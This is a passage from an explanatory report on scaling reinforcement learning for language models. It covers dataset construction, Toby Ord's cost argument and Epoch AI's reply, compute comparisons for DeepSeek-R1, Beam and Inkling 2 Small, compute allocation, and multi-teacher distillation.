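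In this version of SFT, the model learns from every intermediate step. The most useful examples are those that pretraining covered poorly, which are also the ones that are hard for the model. Further examples can interfere with what it has already learned. In experiments with a 9.5-million-parameter model, the error fell and then rose as the SFT set grew.

That result doesn't mean large SFT sets are always worse. In the simpler model the researchers analyse mathematically, the error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions in the problem, then falls as more examples are added. It stays above its earlier minimum only when interference is strong. *OpenThoughts* is consistent with this if its examples interfered little with the model's existing skills.

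The researchers represent reinforcement learning as training on the final answer alone, so an error passes through every step of the reasoning. If each step multiplies the error by 0.5, eight steps reduce it to 0.4% of its original size, leaving the model little to correct. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, eight steps make it about 26 times as large, and training becomes unstable. This instability occurs on tasks that are too unfamiliar, and large amounts of data help prevent it.

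This supports the usual advice to include plenty of problems that are not too hard in reinforcement learning. But the theory leaves out sampling, rewards and advantages, so it doesn't include the main reason impossible problems are useless in RLVR. It offers a possible explanation for the pattern, but the experiments on language models are a better guide.

### Who writes the tasks

Small datasets can take a lot of work to make. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the mental effort of making their examples was hard to scale up. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, used several strong models to remove the easier ones, and examined the solutions together. Guha and colleagues filtered about 3 million questions for the mathematics part of OpenThoughts3. The finished part has about 53,000 questions with 16 answers each, which makes 850,000 examples.

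Models can now do much of this work. In Guha and colleagues' tests, training on the best set of model-written mathematics questions led to an average score of 58.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 58.5% for the best human-written set. Using a small GPT model to select the hardest questions, or those that drew the longest responses, improved scores by 4% to 6% over random selection. Generating several answers to each question worked about as well as finding more questions, which makes it cheap to enlarge a dataset.

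Grading is harder to automate. A program that generates a counting puzzle can also compute the answer, but such puzzles cover little of what people want from a model. *ReSyn* (2026) extends the approach by generating whole environments, each with code that checks the answers. If that code is wrong, a developer can produce thousands of faulty tasks as easily as good ones.

Some methods have a model set its own problems. Li and colleagues argue that developers using them still need to select data carefully, because something has to decide which answers are right. Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter, which is reliable but limited to tasks that code can check. TTRL rewards the answer that the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, TTRL rewards the wrong one. Li and colleagues note that labels chosen this way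 can become less accurate as the problems get harder, which is when developers most need new labels.

Developers have to automate at least part of the work. Lambert estimates that agentic training at the frontier now covers about a million environments, and says the learning signal comes mostly through data engineering. Experts can't write that many tasks by hand, so their time is probably better spent on checking the graders and problems that current models still fail.

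## What reinforcement learning compute costs and where laboratories spend it

Even with good tasks and reliable checkers, a developer has to decide whether more rollouts are worth their cost. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that large increases would soon be unaffordable. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares reinforcement learning compute with inference compute, which a finished model uses each time it answers a question. The argument has four steps:

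1. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning, which costs more every time someone uses the model.
2. The rest of the gain is expensive. It takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to get the improvement that 100 times as much inference compute would give.
3. Developers could afford such increases only because they started with almost no reinforcement learning compute.
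4. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies the whole cost of training.

### Two slopes from one announcement

The second step relies on two plots that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the logarithmic compute axes, but Ord worked out that each axis covered a factor of about 100. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November version of the essay, includes a labelled copy of the plots that confirms this. A later OpenAI plot covers the training of o1 and its successor, o3.

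| Plot | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much compute at one of the two reinforcement learning slopes and about 7,400 times as much at the other. Ord's figure of 10,000 is rounded and based on one slope being half the other.

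Ord also compared how many tokens different models need for the same score. OpenAI's o3 needed about a third as many as o1, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase. But OpenAI hasn't published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so this comparison only weakly supports the rule.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls this evidence thin. It consists of a few data points from one company, and the slope depends on the training method. ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues used in their long runs, improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable tests, although with far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was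 a small part of the total cost, and that better tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then.

The conclusion is very sensitive to errors in the slope. If the slope were twice as steep, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. The slope also affects Ord's estimate that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Each such step in the GPT series took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that using about 1,000 times as much inference compute would give the same gain, and doubling the number of tenfold increases from three to six gives a million. With twice the slope, the estimate would be 1,000. Ord calls the estimate an educated guess.

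### The end of a cheap starting point

The third and fourth steps are simple arithmetic. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold in each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that o1 and o3 may have been near the first two rows. If so, moving from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost by only 9%, which is worthwhile if it saves two thirds of the tokens in every answer. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row. Another million-fold increase would require about a million data centers like the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity.

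In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the third row too, and he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. In the November version, he allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He says in both versions that cheap scaling would end there.

### Information per unit of compute

Ord links the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining, a model learns from a correct next token at every position, while a long rollout may give it only a single pass or fail. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

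A reader of the essay pointed out that wasting a fixed share of compute can't explain a shallow slope. Suppose one method gains 30 points from every tenfold increase in compute, and a second method is identical except that it wastes all but one unit of compute in every 10,000. The second method needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given score, but it gains the same 30 points from every tenfold increase. With compute on a logarithmic scale, its curve is further to the right but just as steep.

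The curve becomes flatter if the inefficiency grows during training, which can happen when rollouts get longer. Compute is roughly the number of steps multiplied by rollout length. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. A method that gains 30 points from ten times as many steps then gains only 15 from ten times as much compute.

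That would be enough to explain the difference between o1's two slopes, though OpenAI hasn't published how the lengths changed. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, answers grew almost linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. Cheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their mathematics run. If longer rollouts are the cause, developers can partly prevent the flattening by limiting length, at least on tasks that don't need long answers.

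### Who pays for longer reasoning

Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better when the two models' answers were equally long, and most of its advantage came from writing answers about 30 times as long. Ord regards these longer answers as the larger cost, because a developer pays for them on every use and for training only once.

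However, letting an untrained model write more doesn't produce the same result. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning is what makes the extra length useful. Epoch AI adds that this training lets models complete tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. So a developer can substitute inference for training, at the exchange rate of 10,000 to 100, only on problems that a model can already solve by thinking for longer.

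The cost of using a given ability also falls quickly. According to Epoch AI, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took o4-mini about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. At that rate, it would fall about fivefold in a year, the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of five to ten times. Within that range, a 30-fold increase in the cost of using an ability would be reversed in about a year and a half to two years.

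Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in costs, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them. Falling costs also help most with abilities that models already have. The newest abilities are still expensive at first, so falling costs weaken Ord's claim about a lasting burden more than the claim about the cost of further progress.

Developers can also train models to be brief. Reflection AI, an American start-up, penalised unnecessary tokens when it trained Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agent tasks. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, told Marshall (2026), in an interview for *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a naive penalty teaches a model to give up, because that uses the fewest tokens, but that with enough reinforcement learning the model learns to be both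 brief and correct. If he is right, more training can reduce the cost of each answer, the opposite of what Ord's first step suggests. The interview includes no comparison with a version of Beam trained without the penalty.

### Reinforcement learning against pretraining in 2026

Lambert compared the GPU-hours that three models used in each stage.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
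|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The last ratio is partly an estimate because Thinking Machines Lab, which made Inkling 2 Small, reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used.

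Ord's arithmetic still holds at these ratios. Starting from Beam's ratio, ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the model's total training compute nearly sevenfold. But at least two developers have gone past the point where Ord expected further gains to start requiring large increases in total compute. The largest laboratories don't publish their reinforcement learning compute, so it is harder to judge whether they got one or two more jumps by increasing it another 10 or 100 times.

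A high ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining can also come from using less compute for pretraining. Between DeepSeek-R1 and Inkling 2 Small, the ratio rose nearly eightyfold, but GPU-hours of reinforcement learning only tripled, while GPU-hours of pretraining fell to about a twenty-fifth. Newer chips do more work per hour, so reinforcement learning compute rose by more than the GPU-hours indicate, and pretraining compute fell by less. Even so, Inkling 2 Small is better evidence of low pretraining compute than of enormous reinforcement learning compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains to both more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run, which included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks.

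Beam is a clearer case of heavy spending. Reflection ran 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts, about 20 times as many as R1-Zero's main run. GPU-hours leave out the cost of sandboxes, the isolated computers in which the model attempts tasks. Marshall reports that, counting experiments and evaluations, the company started about 1.3 billion sandboxes and used up to 883,006 virtual CPUs at once.

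### Why GPU-hours overstate the share

GPU-hours measure how long a developer occupies the machines, not how much arithmetic the machines do. In pretraining, a GPU stays busy because it processes many known tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, it spends much of its time generating rollouts one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the model's active parameters from memory again, and the arithmetic units are often idle during those reads. They are also idle while slow rollouts and software tests finish. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning therefore accounts for a smaller share of FLOPs than of GPU-hours.

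The difference could be large enough to reverse the ranking of the two stages. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU does 40% of its maximum arithmetic during pretraining and 10% during reinforcement learning. Beam's ratio of 1.7 in GPU-hours would then be about 0.4 in FLOPs, and Inkling 2 Small's ratio of 4 would be 1. GPU-hours are the better measure of what a run costs, but FLOPs are better for comparing how much a model learns with each method from a given amount of arithmetic.

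Lambert reproduces figures from SemiAnalysis, a research company, on how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and the shares cover everything the two companies do, not just the training of one model. Even with this smaller share, pretraining would use more compute at the end of the period than at the start if total compute grew more than about tenfold.

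### What the spending implies

Laboratories can see their own scaling curves, so their spending is some evidence about what those curves look like. But a developer can reasonably keep buying something with poor returns. Suppose that a model's score is

a log P + b log R,

where P is pretraining compute, R is reinforcement learning compute, and a and b are the gains from multiplying each by the same factor. For a fixed total, the score is highest when

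R / (P + R) = b / (a + b).

By Ord's figures, using 100 times as much compute for pretraining improves a model as much as using a million times as much for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in pretraining therefore gives three times the gain of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which makes the best share for reinforcement learning a quarter of the compute, whatever the size of the budget. So even if Ord is right about the returns, a developer with a growing budget should keep increasing both.

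Reinforcement learning took over 63% of the two stages' GPU-hours for Beam and about 80% for Inkling 2 Small. With the illustrative utilisation figures, those shares would be about 30% and 50% of FLOPs, which is not very far from a quarter, so the spending doesn't refute Ord's slopes. The spending would also make sense if models learned skills from reinforcement learning that they can't learn from pretraining, such as recovering from mistakes in long tasks, or if developers were running short of good text for pretraining.

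Heavy spending on reinforcement learning does not guarantee a strong model, because a model that keeps improving can still finish behind one that started stronger. PyTorchKR's *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a Korean summary of Reflection's announcement, reports that Beam kept improving as reinforcement learning compute grew but trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of nine results in Reflection's own comparison. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about companies, gives Beam a score of 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11th of the 12 open models it lists. Thinking Machines Lab reports 31 for Inkling 2 Small, which used about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as Beam. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, and the models differ in many other ways.

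### Dividing a fixed budget

The formula assumes that pretraining and reinforcement learning help independently. In the study of chess-playing language models, Shen and colleagues tested how the two interact. They pretrained models on human games, used SFT to teach them to reason, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, they stopped pretraining at different points and spent the rest of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning.

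They summarised the results as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 C_ref).

R is pass@1 on the puzzles, and C is the reinforcement learning compute. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in new games. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The function f rises as the loss falls, and g rises mainly with the number of tokens. A model with more pretraining therefore scores higher at C_ref and gains more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

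With a small budget, spending nearly everything on pretraining worked best, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When the researchers also used their formula to choose the model size, the best share rose from about 20% with a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% with a 680-million-parameter one.

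These shares are measured in FLOPs, and they maximise pass@1. A larger share for pretraining often gave better pass@16, at least in the larger models. A developer who values a wide range of solutions should therefore devote a smaller share to reinforcement learning than one who needs a reliable first answer.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics with 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. But the largest budget in their chess calculations, 10^21 FLOPs, is about a ten-thousandth of what Ord cites for pretraining a frontier model. The finding that reinforcement learning should take a growing share of compute is more likely to hold for frontier models than the exact percentages are.

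Either stage can also be overdone. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch. The 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on language tests rose from about 46% after 20 billion tokens of web text to 52% after 80 billion, but the next 80 billion tokens added less than a point. Mathematics scores after reinforcement learning also improved little beyond 80 billion tokens.

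Increasing the amount of mathematical text from 2 billion to 32 billion tokens still raised accuracy on mathematics questions after SFT from about 5% to 12%, and the extra gain from reinforcement learning tended to grow. Without any such text, reinforcement learning could leave a model worse than SFT alone. Shen and colleagues saw steadier benefits from pretraining, possibly because the chess models had learned from chess games throughout. The choice of pretraining text can matter as much as how a developer divides the compute.

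When Qi and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning on the same 100,000 examples, accuracy peaked after 8 to 16 passes, but pass@16 fell after four passes. Too many passes of supervised fine-tuning also left less for reinforcement learning to improve. These results come from small models and one fixed set of examples, so they don't show where a large model with new tasks would stop improving.

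### Training specialists and merging them

A laboratory also has to divide its reinforcement learning among subjects. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026) gives two reasons to train a separate model for each subject. Mathematics, coding and agent tasks eventually compete when one run includes them all, and different teams can work on the separate models at the same time.

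Subjects compete because they all change the same parameters. Suppose that coding problems pull the parameters twice as hard as mathematics problems, in a partly opposite direction. Write the two pulls as vectors m and c, with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of −0.6 between them. A small step along m + c changes the mathematics reward in proportion to

m · (m + c) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2,

so mathematics gets worse, while coding improves in proportion to 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. If the cosine were positive, each subject would help the other. Microsoft AI found that mathematics problems improved its agent training, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

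Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the method that Xiaomi introduced, merges the specialists afterwards. Each rollout that the student writes goes to the specialist for that subject, called its teacher, which calculates how probable it finds each possible next token. The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence,

Σ s(v) log(s(v) / t(v)),

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. If there are two possible tokens and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, a student that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.51. At 80% and 20%, the loss is 0.04. The word "reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities, so the student pays most for favoring tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely.

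The student learns from its own rollouts, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes. The feedback is also much denser than an ordinary reward. A rollout of 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 comparisons, while RLVR might give a single pass or fail. But training the teachers takes compute first, and the student learns only to match them, so the method spreads what reinforcement learning has already found and doesn't replace the search for better solutions.

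According to Interconnects, Xiaomi used about six teachers for MiMo-V2-Flash, while DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. Nvidia ran the distillation twice, improving the teachers between rounds. Other developers don't use this method. Zhipu trained GLM-5 in separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, and Thinking Machines Lab describes a single run for Inkling 2 Small. No one has published a comparison of these approaches at equal compute on a large model.

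### What researchers expected in 2026

Researchers who train models were more optimistic about reinforcement learning than Ord. In the Interconnects discussion, Timbers said that DeepSeek-R1-style training doesn't seem to saturate with compute. Lambert thought that the newer recipes could keep improving for much longer than the simple one they had used for the open model Olmo 3. He describes reinforcement learning at the frontier as mostly a matter of engineering, stability and throughput.

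In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might not have superintelligent AI by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might become very good at whatever developers put into an environment without generalising to real work. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

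John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, agreed with that scenario and added that progress might be held back by whatever models are still worst at, such as judgement or checking their own work. Charlie O'Neill, of Baseten, wondered how far today's combination of transformers (the usual design of language models) and reinforcement learning is from the best possible learner. All three were describing how progress might disappoint, not predicting that it would. None of them cited the price of compute, which is central to Ord's argument.
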